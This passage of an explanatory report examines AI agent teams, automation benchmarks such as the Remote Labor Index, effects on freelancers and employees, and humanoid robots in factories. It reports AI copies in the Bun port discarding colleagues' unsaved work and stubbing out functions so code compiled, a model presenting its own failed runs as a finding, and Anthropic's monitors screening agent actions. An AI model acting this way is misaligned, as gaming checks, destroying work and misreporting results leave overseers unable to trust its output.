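| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work in a computer terminal | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis gained most because it splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to happen in sequence. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory. The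 agents then used much of their budget on messages.

Better models may gain less from teamwork. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5 percent of the time alone and improved by 70 percent with a lead agent, while Google's started at 28 percent and improved by 164 percent. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents generally lowers performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. In their own tests on office tasks, however, the best teams did slightly better than a single agent, which succeeded 63 percent of the time.

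They also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

Teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average across all tasks and designs. That is evidence against splitting a fixed budget among several agents by default, but a firm with plenty of chips can give each extra agent its own budget. The experiment also measured success rather than speed, and a firm might accept a somewhat worse result if it arrived much sooner. The results for software repair and terminal work are less certain than the others because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

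A newer experiment varied the number of agents developing applications. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, so doubling the team beyond that point more than doubled total token use. But the team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not be the one that finishes first or produces the best application.

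### The port of Bun

The largest well-documented job by a team of AI copies in 2026 was the translation of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and many of its faults came from memory mistakes that Rust would have prevented. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated all of it in 11 days in May, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The figures are self-reported, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude.

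He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide for every copy. After a trial on three files, he set the copies to work on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, automatic loops that handed out tasks and collected the results. Typically one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They shared the model's weaknesses, but not seeing the writer's reasoning should make them less likely to repeat the writer's mistakes.

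The copies initially shared one folder, and about two minutes into the main run some of them began using commands that set aside or discarded everyone's unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four folders, with 16 copies in each at the peak, or 64 in total. Later, when he wanted the code to compile (turn into a program a computer can run), some copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the copies stopped using them within hours. He generally adjusted the workflows instead of correcting the code himself.

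None of the first draft worked. The compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided them among the 64 copies. The copies then worked through the tests that Bun failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner adopted the new code once it passed every test on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

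The work cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's list prices. If three engineers work about 6,000 hours a year in total, that is roughly 28 dollars per hour of human work replaced. The copies read over a hundred tokens for each one they wrote, mostly text the system had already processed and stored. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 faults from the old one. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer and found good evidence that it was running the new Bun, as Sumner had claimed.

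This job suited a team of copies unusually well because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, the copies could translate most files separately, and Bun's tests make over a million automatic checks. A firm designing a new product has no finished version to compare it with, and its staff may disagree about what the product should do.

### A C compiler built by parallel agents

In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini gave 16 agents a less defined job, which was to write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. He describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents had no lead agent and sent one another no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If the task was already taken, the system made the agent choose another. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote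 100,000 lines of code for just under 20,000 dollars. These figures, too, come from an Anthropic employee.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one huge task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. The extra agents became useful only after Carlini found a way to divide the work. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and left a random selection to the new compiler, so that each agent met different bugs.

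The finished compiler can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99 percent of most standard compiler tests. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisation switched off, and it still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini could not get the agents past several of these limits, and near the end new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that software design and long-term maintenance matter more once AI can write the code.

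### Anthropic's agent fleet

Anthropic runs far more agents than either project used. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures for the company's own research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This figure does not show how many were working together. A company can run 30,000 agents as thousands of small, unconnected teams, which avoids most of the work of coordinating them but is not much like running a single large organisation.

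Anthropic supervises the agents mostly with other software. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 cases a week to people.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, which means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude had reached AL5. It based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements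 and that AI systems helped judge AI's work.

METR later examined the company from the inside. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. This is a much smaller effect than one might expect if each of 30,000 agents did a full researcher's work. Progress also depends on the chips available for experiments, and many of the agents may have been doing routine jobs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation matters more.

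## How much office work can AI do without people?

The AI copies that translated Bun could check their work against more than a million automatic tests. Most office work has no such tests and is finished when a client or manager accepts it. To find out how much of it AI can do alone, researchers have to give an AI whole assignments and ask people whether they would accept the results. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) does this, mostly with projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients.

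### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the test. They recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, which had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth $143,991. The average was about $600 per project, but half cost $200 or less and some cost over $10,000.

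Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The AI receives the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work without asking questions. Three trained judges compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but an AI's work could satisfy them and still look amateurish.

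The judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all of the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 3 percent of the work would also agree about 94 percent of the time.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5 percent. About 18 percent of the agents' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36 percent were incomplete, including a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The quality was poor in 46 percent. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

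By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached a rate of 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier version of the results gave Fable 5 16.1 percent, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 would give 16.1 percent, and 38 out of 240 would give 15.8 percent, so the later figure probably includes the missing projects. The difference is small compared with the sampling uncertainty, since treating the 240 projects as a random sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 21 percent.

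Better models account for only part of the sixfold rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison published by Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the original agent then revised it. But the model clearly mattered too, since Opus 4.8 had the same tools and achieved only about half of Fable 5's rate.

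Fable 5 has the highest score on the July leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. That leaderboard predates Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents may well do better now.

### Which projects AI can complete

METR's time horizons rest on the finding that software tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety did not find this pattern in the RLI. When it grouped the projects by how long they had taken a professional, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

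Another test of computer work gives the opposite result. OSWorld 2.0, which Clark describes, has 108 tasks that involve using several programs for work such as preparing documents or handling an insurance claim. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, based on Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of them, and success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. The agents struggled most with keeping track of many items, resolving conflicting information and adapting to changed requirements.

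These results are compatible if tasks can be long for different reasons. Brand and Burnham suggest that the RLI's multimedia projects take people so long because they have many fiddly details. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five short animations, took a freelancer 60 hours. Software can do some fiddly work very fast, but a long office task with a lot to keep track of gives an AI more chances to go wrong. An employer therefore can't tell whether AI can do a piece of work just from how long it takes a person.

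### Why AI cannot yet judge the results

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its threshold so that its acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched the human judges' 3.3 percent. When they tried it on two new models, it overstated the success of both. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, about 2.9 times the human judges' 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, about 2.3 times their 8.33 percent.

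The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress. But it would be a poor substitute for a manager, because even if it never rejected good work, only about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted would have satisfied a client.

The AI judge's mistakes seem to come from the same weakness as the AI workers' mistakes, which is that current agents often operate specialised programs badly. For one project, the agents had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the picture did not show its actual 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the model in the right program and look at its shape to discover this. The reviewing agent improved the work before submission, so AI checking has some value, but a person is still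 needed at the end.

### The cost of an accepted project

The cost test compares what a buyer pays for an acceptable result, so the price of a single attempt can mislead. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt costs that much and 15.8 percent succeed, the cost per accepted project is

$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950

That $950 is more than the $600 a professional charges on average, even before anyone checks the work. But it is an upper bound on the AI's own cost. The researchers set the cap so that most projects would finish without reaching it, so the average attempt cost less than $150.

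The calculation also assumes that the buyer tries every project once and accepts whatever turns out well. A buyer who knew in advance which projects would succeed would give only those to the AI and pay at most $150 for each. The table shows how much this matters if every attempt costs the full $150. The last column adds an assumed half hour of checking at $50 an hour. The RLI's judges needed 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the work with the professional's version, which a client would not have.

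| Projects the buyer gives to the AI | Share that succeed | AI cost per accepted project | Cost including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 15.8% | $950 | $1,110 |
| A selection of promising ones | 50% | $300 | $350 |
| Only those that will succeed | 100% | $150 | $175 |

Across all 240 projects, whether AI saves money depends on choosing the right ones to give it. Trying Fable 5 on every project would cost up to $36,000. If its 38 successes were worth the average of $600 each, they would save $22,800 in professionals' fees, so the buyer would pay about 9 percent more than for people alone. A buyer who knew in advance which projects would succeed would spend $5,700 on the AI and save about 12 percent of the total bill. Mazeika and colleagues call the fall in the cost of the whole set "autoflation". Their measure includes the cost of successful attempts but not of failed ones, so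 it gives the saving for a buyer who knows in advance which projects will succeed.

Trying the AI first saves money on average when its chance of success multiplied by the professional's fee exceeds the combined cost of an attempt and checking it. At a 15.8 percent chance and a $600 fee, the attempt and the check together have to cost less than about $95.

The projects that AI completes may also be worth less than average. At the launch, Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but only 1.2 percent of their total value, because the six it completed were worth about $290 each. If the value of Fable 5's completed projects were below average by the same proportion, the limit would fall from $95 to about $45.

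Buyers have some idea of what AI can do well. They can reasonably try an AI first to separate voices from background music, but should probably hire a professional for an accurate floor plan. They can't predict success perfectly, though, and a failure that looks like a success can cost them far more than the attempt.

The price of an attempt is likely to keep falling. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on a test of professional assignments at about 5 percent of Fable's estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic has also cut its prices. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If an RLI attempt cost 5 percent of $150 and still succeeded 15.8 percent of the time, the AI would cost about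 $47 per accepted project. Checking all the attempts would add almost $160. The buyer's main expense would then be the time people spend checking failed work, so making the model more reliable would save more than cutting its price further.

### Why other tests give higher scores

AI scores far higher on GDPval, an OpenAI test of work from 44 occupations. In February 2026, experts rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro as good as or better than a professional's on 74 percent of GDPval tasks, while the best RLI score was about 4 percent. The score on APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, was 30 percent at the time, but Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows that Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has since reached 75.5 percent. The two APEX scores are not strictly comparable, because Mercor updated the test in between.

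| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 240 projects, mostly freelance | 1,320 tasks written by experts | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law |
| Usual product | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Documents, spreadsheets, reports | Written answers |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | People | People | An AI with a list of facts to check |
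| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The gap is probably mainly due to the different kinds of product the two benchmarks ask for. The RLI includes only work that judges can assess by looking or listening in a web viewer, so it leans towards images, video and 3D models, which AI handles less well than text. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list. The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks included everything the worker needs, but an office worker usually has to find out which price list is current and what the customer really wants.

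About 5 percent of GDPval tasks have become easier with time. They ask for work set at a time that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so an AI with web access can look up what happened.

OpenAI has since built a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. An employer can't work out from that gain alone how often the model matches a professional.

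GDPval is the closer guide to typical office work, because the RLI includes projects that few offices do, such as 3D models of engagement rings. But the RLI better reflects what buyers pay for, which is a finished project. Neither tests talking to clients or working in a team. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on these tests would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

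### An office that tried to automate itself

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch held them to the same standards as its employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, but on every task a manager would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision.

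The failures show how hard the last third can be. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

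*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch had already removed one task from the set because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is a small case of real substitution, and it happened when the model's work became good enough for the staff to accept. On another task, going from 40 to 65 percent of the requirements might reduce the editing needed, but a person would still have to do it.

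### What has happened to freelancers

AI should affect freelance work sooner than salaried employment, because a client can stop posting projects without having to lay anyone off or leave a position empty, as an employer would.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises their working paper. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to care less about who does such work when an AI can help anyone do it passably.

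Other figures show larger falls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. A data company, Vollna, found that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. Some of the decline may be unrelated to AI, because the total number of projects on the platform fell by 19.1 percent in the same half-year and clients may have left for other reasons. The extra fall in entry-level work is better evidence of AI's effect, since clients can most easily do simple jobs with a chatbot.

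Some freelance work is growing. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, though the average income from each fell by 13 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. These findings can both be true if AI projects are larger than others but are getting smaller as more freelancers compete for them. OpenAI and Upwork both have an interest in a hopeful interpretation.

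### What has happened to employees

The best-known evidence on employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University published in 2025 and updated in August 2026. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI had displaced workers widely. One would expect a gap among beginners if firms used AI for simple tasks and stopped hiring people to do them, and the gap matches the fall in entry-level projects on Upwork.

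Remote work is the rival explanation. Jobs that people can do entirely at a computer are the most exposed to AI and the easiest to do from home. New employees learn a lot from the people around them, so a firm whose experienced staff work from home may prefer to hire someone already trained. That would produce a similar gap without any AI. Comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much people work from home would help separate the two causes.

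Wu looked for an effect on graduates and found none. An effect may have been too small for the study to detect, so the result doesn't refute the Stanford finding, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole 19 percent to AI.

Adoption is also too limited for AI to have replaced office workers on a large scale. In 2026 about 22 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. Much of the difference is probably because the Census Bureau counts all US firms, most of which are very small. An organisation can also count as using AI if someone in one department asks a chatbot for help. The same report found that fewer than 10 percent of organisations used AI agents in nearly every business function.

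### Doing tasks and replacing workers

AI's effects are easier to see on Upwork than in employment figures, probably largely because freelance platforms mostly sell tasks, while employers mostly hire people for jobs. A client who wants a leaflet translated needs only the translation. An employed translator also knows which client hates long sentences, answers questions about last year's contract and takes the blame for errors. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, makes a similar point about computer work in general, which is just one task among many in most jobs.

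The post also describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a bulletin for equipment sellers on the park and water projects that local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties, produced the first issues and wrote a marketing plan. That work might have taken an analyst weeks. But the income depends on sellers subscribing and on someone dealing with them when an issue contains errors.

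Clark is more impressed by the speed of change. He asks what will happen to online work when the RLI's automation rate reaches 80 percent, and he bets that AI will gain abilities faster than people can find new things they do better. Mazeika and colleagues give a reason he could be right. Electronic calculators replaced people who calculated for a living, but those people could retrain for work that no calculator could do. An AI general enough to do all current remote work could probably do many of the new jobs too, much as Korinek and Suh argue. But even a rate of 80 percent would not cover tutoring, project management and all other work that depends on dealing with people, because the RLI leaves it out.

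AI can also reduce the number of workers a firm needs without replacing any one of them, by making them more productive, as the AI assistant that raised productivity by 15 percent did. If the firm has no other use for the time saved, it can leave its next vacancy unfilled, and a graduate it would have hired misses out on the job.

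## Can AI-driven machines take over factory and other physical work?

A developer can copy the software that runs a robot as easily as the software for an office agent, but using a thousand copies for welding takes a thousand robots, and someone has to build, install and repair each one. Physical skills also seem harder for AI to learn than office skills. Machines already do a great deal of factory work, but nearly all of them repeat motions that engineers planned in advance.

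### Why physical work is hard for machines

Seeing, walking and grasping come easily to people but not to machines, which is an example of Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do these things very well and people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

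A second explanation is that robots lack training data. Developers could train language models on the trillions of words people had already written, but there is no comparable record of physical skills, such as the finger forces used to tie a shoelace. Developers therefore have to collect much of the data themselves, often by having people steer robots by remote control. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, an article on Chinese factories, says that a basic general-purpose robot model needs tens of millions of hours of real-world data, and that about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. A training centre that opened in the Chinese city of Cixi in May 2026 with 40 robots expects to add more than 90 hours a day, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That is about 33,000 hours a year, so collecting ten million hours in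 a year would take around 300 such centres.

Progress may stay slow if grasping depends on intricate abilities that took evolution an immense time to produce, but if the main obstacle is a lack of data, developers can overcome it by paying for more. The record so far somewhat favours the data explanation. Recognising objects in photographs was once a standard example of the paradox, but neural networks learned to do it once they had enough labelled photographs.

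A recent test by the Californian robot maker Figure supports the same view. In September 2026 it published results for robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never entered before. They finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure ran the test itself, and robots that leave almost half their jobs unfinished are not reliable enough to replace a cleaner, but adding that one dataset greatly improved the results.

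Data will not solve every problem, because some are in the hardware. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which let a worker feel a part begin to slip. Robot hands have far fewer sensors, and many grippers have none. Soft materials are especially difficult to handle because they change shape when a robot touches them. Lou Lingtong, who runs the Chinese sewing-robot company Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, which falls unless you squeeze it but deforms if you do. Aitu claims a 97 percent success rate at separating pieces of fabric, but only for one type of cloth and one kind of product.

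Robots also wear out. The forearm was the part that failed most often when Figure's robots worked at a BMW plant, according to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Dust and reflections can interfere with a robot's cameras, and motors that run all day get hot. A software-only AI agent has none of these problems and can work through the night as long as its data centre has power.

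### Five million fixed robots

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year. The federation defines an industrial robot as an automatic, reprogrammable machine that moves objects or tools and has at least three axes of movement. A typical one is an arm bolted to the floor. An engineer programs its path, and the arm repeats it precisely for years, provided that every part arrives in the same place.

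These robots are often better than people at the tasks that suit them. In loading work that takes a skilled person about 15 seconds per cycle, a fixed arm can take as little as 10, according to City News Service. Yet the world average is only 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 people. Even South Korea, which has the highest ratio, has only about one for every nine. Small and medium-sized firms that often switch products would have to adapt a fixed arm after every change, so many still pay people to load and unload their machines.

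Tesla found out how hard the remaining work can be when it tried to automate almost all of it. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted the Model 3 factory to run with very few people and aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla built only 2,425 in the last quarter of that year. One robot kept failing to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and lay them on battery packs. Engineers eventually compared cars with and without the mats, found no noticeable difference in noise, and removed the mats. Tesla also tore out a complicated network of conveyor belts. In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". The company reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, after adding workers and setting up another assembly line in a tent.

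The Model 3 line is good evidence that fixed automation handles soft parts badly, as well as products whose design is still changing. It is weaker evidence about robots that learn, because Tesla's machines in 2017 mostly followed programmed paths. The mats also show why a factory benefits from people who can question a step, since even a machine that laid every mat perfectly would have been doing useless work.

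### How many humanoids exist, and where they are

A humanoid robot has arms and roughly human proportions, and usually legs, so it can work in places built for people. Makers hope one design will do many jobs, with new software for each. IDC, a market research firm, counted close to 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About 18,500 shipped in all of 2025. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of the 2026 robots went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30 percent went into real-world work, up from about 16 percent in 2025.

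Those percentages imply that about 10,500 humanoids went into real-world work in the eighteen months to June 2026, or one for every 480 industrial robots. The number in factories must be smaller, since ITHome's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026) reports that IDC also found them in other settings, including shops, tourism and private homes.

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, however, put sales for the same half-year at 36,000, according to World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026). Frost & Sullivan's revenue figure works out to about $15,000 a robot, roughly half of IDC's average of $29,600, so its count probably includes more small, cheap models. On either count, most of these robots are used to teach students, entertain visitors or produce data.

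Chinese companies built about 95 percent of the humanoid robots in IDC's count. Agibot shipped about 8,600 and Unitree 5,000, while Figure shipped only dozens, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in autumn 2026. According to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, Tesla stopped building two car models to make room, and will keep this year's robots inside the company for testing and data collection.

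### Humanoids at ZhaoFeng

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has one of the better-documented deployments. It uses 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics at 15 workstations, where they load and unload more than ten types of part. At first the robots could not hold the parts steadily. They managed it after about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated changes to the software and grip force. Oil stains, changing light and passing workers caused further trouble. Simulated data alone brought the robots' model to a score of 30 to 60, and data from training grounds brought it to about 80. The robots passed 98 percent only with data from the production line.

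A loading cycle takes a Kuavo robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15, so the robot works at around 40 percent of human speed. With a 98 percent success rate and about 96 cycles an hour, each robot would fail roughly twice an hour, and a group of 15 would have a failure about every two minutes. Some of these failures may be fumbles that the robot can correct on its own.

City News Service reports that the robots ran for about 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts in their first year. A skilled worker taking 15 seconds per part could handle 60,000 in 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks. If the 1,000 hours are the group's total, each robot ran for about 67 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only four parts an hour. Either way, the robots replaced very little labour, and the year is best understood as a long period of training and adjustment.

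ZhaoFeng hopes to shorten the cycle to 15 seconds. According to City News Service, humanoids will probably not take on wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least eight years.

### Figure at BMW and Digit at GXO

Figure's robots worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, during an 11-month project that ended in 2025. They moved sheet-metal parts from racks to a fixture, where a conventional fixed robot welded them. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots worked ten-hour weekday shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The robots had to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target in two seconds. Figure's goal was for them to complete a full shift without human help.

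Figure's advertised claim that its robots contributed to more than 30,000 cars is true but makes the work sound larger than it was. The work averaged three parts per car, and the running time equals about six months of ten-hour shifts at one workstation. After an earlier trial, BMW Group announced that no Figure robots were then at the plant and that it had set no timetable for their return, which gave outsiders reason to check such claims. BMW has since confirmed the longer project. It describes humanoids as a supplement to its existing automation and is now testing another company's model in Leipzig.

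Digit, a humanoid robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins, called totes, at a warehouse that the logistics firm GXO runs in Georgia. Sellers considers this a small volume for a large distribution centre. Agility claims that Digit moved about 25,000 totes with 98 percent accuracy at the car-parts maker Schaeffler. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, gives a total of more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customers' sites, which is about as many hours as 31 full-time employees work in a year.

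Agility's accounts are a better check than its tote counts because they show what customers have paid. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the company's stock-market filing, finds that Agility earned a total of $213,349 from deployments and related services in 2025. That would rent about two robots for a year at the price Agility now plans to charge. Most of its $1.8 million in sales came from selling robots outright, and nearly two thirds of the total came from parties connected with the company, such as investors. Agility has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots, but the customer's commitment depends on the robots reaching certain milestones.

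Some Chinese companies claim faster robots. People's Daily reports that a PIABOT Robotics machine cuts screw threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, a job that took a worker about 18. Eight Agibot robots loaded and unloaded parts on a tablet production line around the clock for six days. In November, the phone and car maker Xiaomi showed two humanoids sorting car parts for an eight-hour shift, but it didn't publish how many parts they sorted or how often people stepped in, according to Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* (2026). These results suggest that speed is not a permanent obstacle, but they don't show that one robot can move between such jobs. That ability is the main reason to build a humanoid instead of a cheaper single-task machine.

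Agibot's experience also suggests how much copying software speeds up deployment. Its first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one to two weeks, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Even the later workstations needed a visit from an engineer, which a new copy of an office agent does not.

### What an hour of robot work costs

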